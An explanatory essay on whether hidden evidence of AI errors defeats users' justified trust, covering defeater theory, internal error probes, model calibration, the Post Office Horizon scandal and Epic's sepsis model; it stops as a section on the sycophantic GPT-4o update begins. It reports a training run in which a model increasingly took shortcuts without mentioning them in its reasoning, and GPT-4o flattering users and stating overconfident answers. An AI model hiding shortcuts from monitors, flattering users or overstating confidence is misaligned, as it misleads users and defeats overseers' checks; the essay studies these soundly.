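# Do undisclosed AI reliability problems defeat users' justified trust?

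## What would it mean for hidden evidence to defeat justified trust?

A person can lose justification for a belief by learning something new that makes her original grounds insufficient. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, call this new information a defeater. In textbook cases, the believer knows about the defeater. Users of AI systems often do not, because the information that counts against an answer may be inside the model or in the developer's files, where they cannot look. Philosophers disagree about whether such hidden information can take away a user's justification, her knowledge, both or neither.

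Suppose a user asks an AI assistant about tax rules for small businesses. The assistant gets 900 out of 1,000 such questions right, and she has checked enough answers over the months to know roughly how accurate it is. An internal signal that she never sees flags 150 of the 1,000 answers, of which 80 are wrong and 70 right. Of the 850 unflagged answers, 20 are wrong. These figures are invented, but researchers have found broadly similar internal signals in real models.

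| | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Flagged | 150 | 70 | 80 | 70/150, about 47% |
| Unflagged | 850 | 830 | 20 | 830/850, about 98% |

The overall figure is the weighted average of the other two: 0.15 × 0.467 + 0.85 × 0.976 = 0.90. The signal catches 80 of the 100 errors but also flags about 8% of the right answers (70 of 900). A user who could see it and refused to believe anything flagged would avoid 80 false beliefs but miss 70 true ones. She would also have reason to be more confident in the other 850 answers than she is now.

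Now she asks another question of the same kind. The answer comes back flagged, she sees only the answer, and she believes it.

### Justification, truth and knowledge

A belief is justified when the person holds it on adequate grounds or by a good method. Most philosophers accept that a justified belief can be false, as Beddor (2026) points out in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, whereas nobody can know something false. So if the flagged answer is wrong, the user does not know it, however good her grounds were. If it is right, she may still not know it, because truth is not enough for knowledge. Beddor's example is a person who believes, for no good reason, that the number of stars is even, and happens to be correct. Epistemologists generally hold that even a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge when the believer is right by luck. This leaves room for the view that the hidden flag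 takes away the user's knowledge but not her justification.

If an object looks red to you, you are normally justified in believing that it is red. If you then learn that a red light is shining on it, you are no longer justified, unless you learn something further. Graham and Lyons use this case in *The Structure of Defeat* to distinguish prima facie justification, which a belief has before one considers what counts against it, from ultima facie justification, which it has if it is still justified after one considers all of that. Learning about the light removes your ultima facie justification, though the object's look still gives you prima facie justification.

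The user clearly has some initial justification for her belief, because she has a long and mostly good record to go on and has noticed nothing that sets this answer apart from the rest. The dispute is over whether the flag defeats that justification in the way the red light defeats the observer's.

### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

In *Justification and Defeat*, the philosopher John Pollock (1994) used the red light to distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the connection between the evidence and the conclusion. The red light is an undercutting defeater. It gives us a reason to doubt the connection between looking red and being red, but no reason to deny that the object is red, since red objects also look red under red lights.

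Graham and Lyons quote the formal definition from a later book by Pollock and Joseph Cruz. A mental state M, such as an experience or a belief, is a reason for a person to believe p if she could become justified in believing p by basing her belief on M. Another state M* is a defeater for that reason if she could be in both states at once and the two together would not be a reason to believe p. M* is a rebutting defeater if it is also a reason to believe that p is false, and an undercutting defeater if it is instead a reason to doubt or deny that she would be in M only if p were true. In Graham and Lyons's simpler version, a rebutting defeater is a reason to believe not-p, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to believe that one's reasons for p are inadequate. Their version also allows degrees of defeat, unlike the original wording.

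If the user found a rule on the tax authority's website that contradicted the assistant, that rule would be a rebutting defeater. The flag is closer to a case about testimony in Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*. Pollock imagines that Herbert, an ornithologist, tells him that not all swans are white. Then Simon, whom Pollock regards as very reliable, says, "Don't believe Herbert. He is incompetent." Simon has offered no opinion about swans, and Herbert may be right by accident, but Herbert's word is no longer a good enough reason to believe the claim. The flag bears on the assistant's word as Simon's remark bears on Herbert's, except that the user never learns of the flag.

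People often reason from "this is an A, and most As are B" to "this is a B", a pattern Pollock called the statistical syllogism. The user reasons this way when she moves from the assistant's 90% record to belief in its latest answer. *Probable Probabilities* (Pollock 2007) describes subproperty defeat as the basic way to defeat such an inference. Let G be the property of being this assistant's answer to a question of this kind, F the property of being right, and H the property of being flagged. The user infers F from G because prob(F/G) = 0.90. Subject to a technical restriction on which properties may be used, if the answer also has H, and prob(F/G&H) is lower than prob(F/G), this information is an undercutting defeater. Here the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.47. If it had fallen only to 0.80, she could still have drawn a weaker inference from the premise that flagged answers are right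 80% of the time. At 0.47 she can't use the statistical syllogism to infer that the answer is right, because it requires a probability above one half.

Flagged answers are wrong 53% of the time. Because this is more than half, the flag is also a reason to believe that the answer is wrong under Pollock's rule. But the strength of such a reason rises with the probability, so this one is very weak. In practice, it makes sense to suspend judgement about a flagged answer, and it would be odd to conclude from the flag that the assistant had made a mistake. The flag is therefore best treated as an undercutting defeater.

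The defeater has two parts. In the 1994 paper, Pollock describes the observer as knowing both that the object is under red lights and that red lights can make things look red when they are not. The user would likewise need to know both that this answer carries a flag and what flags mean. If she read the table above but could not see which answers carried flags, the chance that this answer is right would still be 90% as far as she could tell. If she saw an unexplained yellow icon beside the answer, she would have little idea what to do with it. The figure drops to 47% only if she has both pieces of information. A developer can withhold either one, and that may be enough to leave her estimate unchanged.

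A defeater can itself be defeated. *Defeaters in Epistemology*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of widgets that look blue on an assembly line under a blue light. An observer who carries one out of the light and sees that it is still blue regains her justification, even though the light is still on. A user who saw the flag and then found the same rule on the tax authority's website would also regain justification. The flag would still be accurate about flagged answers in general, but it would no longer count against this one.

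### Having a defeater, lacking it, and lacking it when one should not

On the definition just given, M* must be a state of the believer. The flag is an entry in a server log, not a state of the user, so as the case stands it is not a defeater for her in Pollock's sense. Anyone who thinks it harms her position must be using "defeater" more broadly. Small changes to the case illustrate the broader uses.

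Suppose the assistant displays the flag next to its answer and the user has read the table. She now has the defeater, and if she keeps believing the answer with the same confidence and for the same reasons, her belief is no longer justified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such defeaters mental state defeaters and reports that philosophers of very different schools accept them.

Suppose instead that the display is switched off by default, that her firm requires staff to switch it on for tax work, and that she has never bothered. She does not have the evidence but arguably should have had it. Graham and Lyons illustrate the idea with a letter lying under a doormat, unread by someone who for some reason ought to have looked there. Simion, in *Defeat*, gives the more lifelike example of a doctor near retirement who has stopped reading the medical literature and still believes that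 stress causes stomach ulcers, when it is common knowledge that bacteria do. Simion's verdict is that the doctor's belief is not justified. The usual name for this alleged loss is normative defeat, and whether it really happens is in dispute. (The philosopher Jennifer Lackey uses the same term for cases in which the believer already has the counterevidence and ignores it.)

In the original case, the flag exists only in the developer's records. The user cannot access it and has neglected no duty by failing to look. She would lose her justification if she learned about the flag and what flags mean. Such facts are called factual or propositional defeaters. The label can mislead, since the philosophers who introduced these defeaters were trying to explain why some justified true beliefs are not knowledge. In the widget example, a shining blue light may stop an observer from knowing that a widget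 is blue while she remains fully justified in believing it. Graham and Lyons reject the category altogether because they reject the theory of knowledge it belongs to.

Evidence that someone should have had, like other defeating facts she is unaware of, would remove her justification if she learned it. It differs from those other facts in that she should have had it. Much therefore depends on whether an ordinary user has any obligation to look for signs of error, and whether there is anywhere she could look.

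### Two theories of justification

Evidentialism, in Beddor's formulation, is the view that a person is justified in believing p at a given time if and only if her total evidence at that time supports believing p. Many evidentialists hold that evidence ultimately consists of experiences, or of other mental states that a person can find by reflection. On that view, whether she is justified depends entirely on what is accessible to her. For the user, this means the answer on her screen, what she remembers of the assistant's record, and whatever else she knows about tax and software. Evidentialism can account for defeat without further principles, because part of her evidence may support the answer while her total evidence does not.

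In the simplest version of reliabilism, a belief is justified if and only if it was produced by a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. The process need not be perfect, and Alvin Goldman, who did most to develop the theory, thought it a mistake to expect an exact threshold. Reliability usually depends on facts that a person cannot establish by reflection alone. Vision is a reliable guide to nearby objects, Beddor observes, but would not be in a world full of mirages. So two people could have identical experiences and memories, yet only one of them be justified. Whether a process counts as reliable also depends on how it is described. "Believing this assistant about tax" produces a true belief 90% of the time and "believing this assistant when its answer is flagged" 47% of the time, and both descriptions fit what the user did. This is an example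 of the generality problem. Reliabilism also needs an account of defeat because, as Simion notes, it is a theory of prima facie justification, and reliabilists have proposed several.

### Trust and reliance

So far the question has been about belief in a single answer. Trust is broader, and people can easily confuse attitudes that have different objects.

The user relies on an output when she acts on it, for instance by filing a return based on what the assistant told her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* follows the philosopher Richard Holton, who holds that to rely on something happening is to plan on it, which a person can do while doubting that it will happen. For this reason, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, object to studies that measure programmers' trust by how often they accept generated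 code. A programmer short of time may accept code she does not trust, and many programmers use these tools despite doubting their accuracy.

Faulkner's *Testimony and Trust* describes a predictive sense of trust, in which trusting something means relying on it and believing that this will turn out well, as when one trusts a car to start. The user trusts the assistant in this sense. Her trust is also limited to particular tasks. It has the usual form "A trusts B to do X", so she may trust the assistant on tax but not on medicine. Because predictive trust includes a belief, it can have good or bad grounds, and whatever defeats the justification for the belief weakens the case for the trust.

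Trust in the developer is trust in people. Most philosophers think trust between people is reliance plus something more, but they disagree about what. For Annette Baier, the difference is that someone we trust can betray us, while something we merely rely on can only disappoint us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an alarm clock, which does not betray its owner when it breaks. Whether anyone can trust an AI system in this fuller sense is contested, as Baltes and colleagues report, partly because it is doubtful that such a system could betray anyone. The people who build it clearly could. The user may trust them to be competent and to tell her what she needs to know to use their product safely. If they knew about the flags and kept quiet, they let her down.

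Both works also distinguish justified trust from well-grounded trust. Trust is justified when the person has good grounds for it, and well-grounded when the thing they trust is in fact trustworthy. Baltes and colleagues show that neither guarantees the other. If someone relies on forged performance reports that she has no reason to suspect, her trust is justified but not well-grounded. Trusting a good system without any evidence is well-grounded but unjustified.

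For the tax user, the distinction gives different results depending on what she trusts. A 90% record may well make her trust in the assistant well-grounded if she uses it for work where one error in ten does little harm. Her trust that it will be right on the questions it flags is not well-grounded, because it gets fewer than half of those right. If she trusts the developer to warn her about doubtful answers, that trust is misplaced even if the assistant serves her well for years. None of this settles whether any of her trust is unjustified. To say that hidden evidence defeats her justified trust is to claim that her grounds were good enough and that something she has never seen has made them inadequate. Showing that the system or its developer did not deserve her trust does not establish that.

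### An unreliable system and undisclosed evidence about it

The tax case combines a weakness in the assistant with a fact about who has evidence of it, and either could occur alone. Without the signal, the assistant would still give 100 wrong answers in 1,000 and do badly on the same 150 questions, but nobody would have evidence of this to withhold from the user. Or suppose that the assistant is right 90% of the time on every sort of tax question, but the developer has on file a botched test that puts the figure at 50%. The developer then has undisclosed evidence that the system is unreliable, even though it isn't. If the user read the file and had no reason to suspect the test, she would acquire a defeater, though a misleading one.

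Disclosing a problem is likewise different from repairing it. Showing her the flags would let her sort the answers into those she can believe with more confidence than before and those she ought to check, but it would not correct any of them.

Neither theory of justification, in the basic form given above, takes into account evidence that the believer lacks. A simple reliabilist who denies that the user is justified does so because of how often the process goes wrong, and would deny it even if the developer had no record of the errors. An evidentialist considers only the evidence the user has, which doesn't include the developer's files. A further principle is needed to explain how the hidden evidence itself, rather than the errors it is evidence of, could undermine her justification.

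## What do AI systems register about their own errors that users never see?

A language model computes far more than the text it shows users. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations or a hidden state. The model uses the last layer's list to calculate a probability for every token it might write next. Many models also write out some reasoning before they answer, but users typically see the answer and perhaps some of the reasoning. Researchers have looked for signs of error in the activations, probabilities, reasoning and answers, and in the confidence that models state when asked.

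### Training a probe

Researchers look for such signs in the activations using a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict a property such as error. Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on activations to detect false statements in 2023, according to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026). In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes could recover both the model's own answer and the correct one from the activations during simple sums, and a mismatch between the two predicted a mistake.

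Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes on nine open models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. For each model they proceeded as follows:

1. They gave the model 100 problems from a mathematics benchmark called MATH-500 and had it write a step-by-step solution to each.
2. They compared each final answer with the answer key and labelled it 1 if wrong and 0 if right.
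3. They ran each problem and solution through the model again and saved the activations at the last token, for a number of layers.
4. For each layer they fitted a logistic regression, which assigns a weight to every number in the list so that the weighted sum tends to be high for wrong solutions and low for right ones.
5. They scored each layer by cross-validation, fitting on four fifths of the problems and testing on the remaining fifth, five times over. They kept the best layer and refitted its probe on all 100 problems.

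The probe is a formula, p(error | h) = σ(w · h + b), where h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Because there are many activations and few examples, the weights can easily fit the examples by chance, so the fitting procedure penalises large weights. The probe needs an answer key only during training.

### Yuan and colleagues' results

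The best result came from Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. On 200 new problems, its probe had an AUROC of about 0.95, meaning it would give a randomly chosen wrong solution a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one about 95% of the time. Checking whether the model's answers agreed across five attempts at each problem gave an AUROC of 0.82, and using the model's stated confidence gave 0.67. The invented tax flag, which catches 80% of errors and flags 8% of right answers, would score about 0.86.

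When the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, its ratings averaged 4.87 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. In one wrong solution, about a farmer whose 52 cows each give 5 litres of milk a day, the model correctly calculated 260 litres a day but then multiplied by 30 to get the total for a week. It rated its confidence at 5, while the probe gave an error score of 0.93.

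Yuan and colleagues report that 65% of wrong solutions had both a confidence rating of at least 4 and a probe score above 0.5. That figure mostly reflects how many wrong solutions the probe flagged, because at least three quarters of all wrong solutions must have been rated 4 or 5 to average 4.55 on a scale that stops at 5.

They also tried to use the signal to make the models more accurate, in four ways:

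- They subtracted the "error direction", which the probe's weights define, from the activations while the model was writing. Accuracy changed by between −6 and +4 percentage points.
- They generated 12 solutions per problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. The 3B model got 62% right this way, against 75% when they took the most common answer.
- They prompted the models to revise their solutions. Revising everything cost 3 points, and revising only the answers known to be wrong gained 1.
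- They blended activations from a right solution into a new attempt at the same problem. An equal blend cut the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The experiments do not quite establish this. An intervention that destroys the output is weak evidence of what the signal does in normal operation, and on the problems used for the blending test, subtracting the error direction raised a 7B model's score from 33% to 47%. But even a signal that cannot repair an answer can warn someone that the answer may be wrong. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used a probe to decide which answers a 2.6B model should withhold, and accuracy on the 70% it still gave rose by 4.2 points.

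### How well the results hold up

The nine models differed a good deal:

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, cross-validated | AUROC, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.94 | not given |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
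| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.76 | not given |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.96 | not given |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.98 | not given |

Four models have only cross-validated scores, which tend to overstate a probe's performance because Yuan and colleagues used the same scores to choose the layer. The smallest model's probe fell from 0.92 to 0.72 on new problems, although three others improved. The 0.98 for the largest model therefore needs confirming. That model also solved only a third of the problems, fewer than the 3B model, and the researchers limited step-by-step solutions to 512 tokens. If many of its "wrong" solutions were unfinished, the probe may have learned to detect truncation. Kirin ran into this problem with a different model and benchmark. With a limit of 224 tokens, 61% of answers counted as correct, but with 448 tokens, 94% of the answers that could be graded were correct.

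Yuan and colleagues also say that the signal is present from the first reasoning step, before any error appears in the text. A probe on that step alone scored 0.79, which they describe as 98% of full-trace performance. The result comes from 89 solutions, with a confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.84, and the full-trace score in that comparison is 0.80, not 0.95. A classifier given only the first step's text scored 0.59, and they treat the difference as information that does not appear in the text. But their text classifier used word frequencies, so it could not check a calculation or follow an argument. In the cow example, anyone who knows how many days are in a week can find the mistake by reading the solution.

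A probe might also succeed by detecting that a problem is hard, rather than that a particular solution is wrong. To test this, Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Wrong solutions generally scored higher (0.48 against 0.28 in the 3B model), but the gap was small in the 14B model (0.50 against 0.45). The DeepSeek model, the only one of the nine trained specifically for reasoning, showed no reliable difference (p = 0.447), but only 14 problems had both right and wrong solutions for that model, so the test had little chance of detecting a difference.

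All of this concerns mathematics. When the researchers applied the same probes to ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, AUROC dropped to 0.54 and 0.55, little better than guessing. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports more mixed results for probes trained on one question set and tested on another. A Llama model's probes kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while those of a Gemma and a Qwen model did worse on average than that guess. A probe that helps a developer detect errors in mathematics may therefore be no use for detecting errors in answers about tax.

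### Whether the evidence is only inside the model

Users would miss little if a careful reader could find the same warning signs in the answer. Villuri and colleagues tested how many of these signs can be found only with access to the model's activations. They asked a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, whether each of 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from a set of premises. The model answered YES every time, but a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

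Most of this information was also present in the model's output probabilities. The model always gave YES a higher score than NO, but the margin tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid, and the margin alone had an AUROC of 0.89. Requiring a larger margin before counting the answer as YES raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8B model, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than the margin's.

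They found even less hidden information when models wrote conclusions in their own words. Ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it looked complete, predicted correctness about as well as the probes or better, because these models often failed by writing fragments. The tasks were artificial and no model was larger than 8B parameters, so the result may not hold for fluent answers from larger systems, whose errors are less obvious.

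Kirin's experiments suggest that a model's early reasoning carries a signal of whether it will succeed, and that at most part of this signal is hidden from readers. A probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in solutions that had not yet stated an answer, predicted success on logic puzzles with an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.52 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had chosen. On a second set of puzzles, those probabilities and simple facts about the question did about as well as the probe. Question difficulty can't fully explain the probe's results, because when the model answered the same question once correctly and once incorrectly, the probe scored the correct attempt higher 74% of the time, though there were only 73 such pairs. But another language model, which Kirin trained to read the same 48 tokens, predicted correctness about as well as the probe, so much of the signal was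 in the text, where a skilled reader could find it.

Other researchers have found similar confounds. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted, before a model had written any code, whether the code would pass its tests. Request length also predicted this better than chance, although the probe remained predictive after controlling for length. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) calls the internal signal "less settled than its headline results suggest", which seems fair.

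Even a good probe misses errors. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and Miehling, 2026) studied wrong solutions from an 8B reasoning model. Their probe, with its cutoff at the midpoint, missed 81% of the cases where a single step had made the solution unrecoverable. None of their probes located the failing step more accurately than a rule based only on the solution's length.

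### What larger models state about their confidence

Outsiders can read a model's activations only when its developer releases the weights, so they mostly study stated confidence in the most capable commercial systems. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, but this doesn't necessarily help anyone find the mistakes. If an assistant is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its users cannot tell which answers to check.

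Small models often report nearly the same high confidence however accurate they are. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested a 2-billion-parameter model on degraded images. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, including one in which it was right only 22% of the time. An internal measure of its confidence detected errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.99.

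Results for larger models vary. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked models for a probability with each multiple-choice answer. Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence followed its accuracy closely, with a calibration error of 0.059 (zero is perfect). Gemini 3.1 Pro's error was 0.115, though it answered the most questions correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's confidence had little relation to its accuracy. On a proof task, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found average errors of 0.12 or 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, while some other models were usually off by 70 to 90 percentage points.

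Newer models have not all improved. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It estimated its chance of success at 62% on average and settled about 10% of them. Selecting problems by the model's own high estimates would produce some overconfidence, but hardly enough to explain such a gap.

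So the contrast Yuan and colleagues draw between informative internal states and uninformative ratings fits small models better than the best-calibrated large ones. The contrast can also fail because the internal states are themselves uninformative. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) probed Gemma 3 27B just before it answered multiple-choice questions. The activations separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, no better than the 0.62 from a calibrated measure of the model's confidence.

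### When training removes a visible sign

Written reasoning can also show that something has gone wrong, but training can remove that evidence. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a run that trained a model's written reasoning directly. The passage concerns shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well on a task without doing what it was meant to require. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

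Solutions that looked like shortcuts became 26% more common over the same run. In a comparable run, after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and was not part of any production model, and a shortcut is not the same as a factual error. Still, the absence of suspicious reasoning was a less reliable sign at the end of training than at the start that the model was not taking shortcuts, even for the developer's own staff.

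### Awareness, and who has the evidence

Discussing the wrong answer about the cows, Yuan and colleagues write that the model "knows it is wrong but does not say so". Their experiments show that a trained classifier, or probe, can predict errors from the model's activations. This is enough under Villuri and colleagues' definition, by which a model knows something to the degree that a linear classifier can predict it from the activations. By that standard, a tree knows about past droughts, since a trained person can read them from its rings. Kirin compares a probe to a stethoscope, which picks up what the patient may not hear, and stresses that the experiments do not show that the model uses the signal.

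For a model to be aware of its errors in a more ordinary sense, the information would at least have to affect what the model does next. There is some evidence that it does. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), researchers altered activations at the line break after an answer, and the model's stated confidence rose or fell accordingly. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that activations at the same position predicted which wrong answers a model would reject on review, and which it could correct, better than its overt behaviour did. This is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' failed attempts at self-correction. But a state that influences a model's confidence may be a poor indicator of whether the model is right, as in Gemma 3 27B, and a probe may find a reliable indicator that the model never uses.

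A model with special access to its own errors should predict them better than another model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which questions Llama would answer correctly, without showing them its answers. Llama's predictions were 77.6% accurate and Qwen's were 78.2%. This gives little support to the idea that models have self-knowledge, though the training may have failed to bring out a private signal. The argument about users needs only the claim that a classifier can read the signal, which has better evidence behind it.

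Before anyone trains a probe, a model's activations may correlate with its errors, but nobody can tell from them that a particular answer is doubtful. To turn the activations into evidence, someone must collect answers whose correctness is known, fit the probe's weights, and check the probe on questions of the relevant kind. Even then, evidence about a particular user's answer exists only once someone runs the probe on it and reads or stores the score.

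Developers can monitor signals that may reveal a model's errors. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's report lists "introspection probes" among the safeguards that operate while its models are in use, although the report presents them as safety and security measures, not as a way to catch wrong answers. Output probabilities are easier to obtain because the model already computes them for every token, but they need to be checked against known answers before they mean much. The raw scores of Villuri and colleagues' smallest model favoured YES on every question, and only a comparison across questions showed which answers to doubt. A developer who stores such scores without checking them has data that could support a warning, but does not yet have evidence that any particular answer is wrong.

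## What reliability evidence have developers and vendors kept from users?

Evidence about a whole system is usually more ordinary than signals inside a model. It may be a support log, a test result or a note from someone who tried the product and disliked it. Developers and vendors have often had such evidence while users kept relying on the system. The best-documented case involves accounting software, not AI.

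### Horizon and the Known Error Log

From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, a system that Fujitsu supplied and supported, in its branches across the UK. Subpostmasters, who run branches as independent businesses, entered sales and payments, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to make up the difference. It also prosecuted hundreds of postmasters and employees for theft and fraud based on these shortfalls, according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, on the blog Bentham's Gaze.

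Fujitsu's support engineers kept a database of problems called the Known Error Log. Over the years they wrote thousands of entries, each describing a problem's symptoms and how support staff should deal with it. A subpostmaster with an unexplained shortfall saw only the figure on the screen. The helpline gave callers no access to the log, and many subpostmasters remember staff telling them that nobody else was having trouble.

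People well beyond Fujitsu's support desk knew about some faults. In 2010, Fujitsu and Post Office staff met to discuss the "receipts and payments mismatch". If a subpostmaster followed certain steps at the end of an accounting period, a discrepancy vanished from the counter screen but stayed in the central accounts, so the branch wrongly appeared to balance. According to the meeting notes, the problem affected about 40 branches. The notes also record warnings that branches might lose confidence in Horizon if the problem became widely known, and that it might affect court cases in which subpostmasters were disputing Horizon's figures. That autumn a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmistress in Surrey, of theft. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon's faults, but the prosecution did not give them the notes.

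The log came out because 555 subpostmasters sued. The Post Office argued that the log was Fujitsu's and outside its control. It described the log as a guide to working around minor problems, and said that to the best of its knowledge nothing in it could affect the accuracy of a branch's accounts. The claimants eventually obtained the entries, and their IT expert used them to trace bugs. In the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser rejected the Post Office's account. He found that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that bugs in it and in its 2010 replacement could create false shortfalls, though the version in use at the time of the trial was much better. An appendix to the judgment, the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists the years in which branches experienced each fault, starting with the receipts and payments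 mismatch.

The Post Office had received a plainer warning years before the trial. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister at a firm that prosecuted for the Post Office, advised that its expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had known of bugs in Horizon and failed to mention them in evidence. Clarke wrote again in August after hearing that someone had ordered staff to shred minutes of a weekly call about Horizon's problems. The Post Office stopped using the witness and had lawyers review past cases, but convicted subpostmasters learned of Clarke's advice only in 2020. The next year the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, holding that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose had made fair trials impossible. Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

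The law of evidence made it harder for defendants to defend themselves without Fujitsu's log. Before 2000, anyone using a computer record as evidence in a criminal trial had to prove that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and since then courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is explicit evidence to the contrary, according to a UK government press release. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had said that this arrangement would work fairly. But a subpostmaster could rebut the presumption only with evidence of faults. The best evidence was in Fujitsu's log, which the prosecution, who benefited from the presumption, could have obtained more easily than the defendant.

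A UK government call for evidence on the presumption sums it up as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show that it is not. The Ministry of Justice opened the 12-week call in January 2025, according to New Law Journal's *Computer evidence under scrutiny* (2025). The presumption was still in place in March 2026, when a speaker in a House of Lords debate called it an absurdity and asked the minister to follow the matter up in the rules for civil as well as criminal courts (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

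### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, offers hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen. By 2021 hundreds of hospitals were using it. Epic had given its customers AUROC figures of 0.76 to 0.83, but very little independent evidence of the model's accuracy had been published.

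Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They found an AUROC of 0.63. With a threshold inside Epic's recommended range, the results were as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
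| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only about one alert in eight was correct. An alert might have made the most difference for patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. The model identified 183 of these patients, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

Part of the gap between the two sets of figures comes from how predictions are counted. The 0.63 treats each hospital stay as a single prediction. When Wong and colleagues scored individual predictions over windows of 4 to 24 hours, the AUROC was 0.72 to 0.76, close to the bottom of Epic's range. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. It also said that its customers' administrators could look up the formula, the inputs and accuracy figures. That is a fair answer for hospitals, but the access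 Epic described was for administrators, not for the nurses who saw the alerts or for patients.

Epic may not have had evidence that its model would perform this badly in Michigan, because finding out required a test. Any hospital with the model and enough past records could have run one.

In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model depend less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. Relying on antibiotic orders was a problem because a doctor who orders them often already suspects an infection. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the original model added to what doctors knew. The model's AUROC was 0.62 when only scores from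 before a patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted, and 0.53, barely better than guessing, when only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture were counted.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, describes what the company's staff knew before the release.

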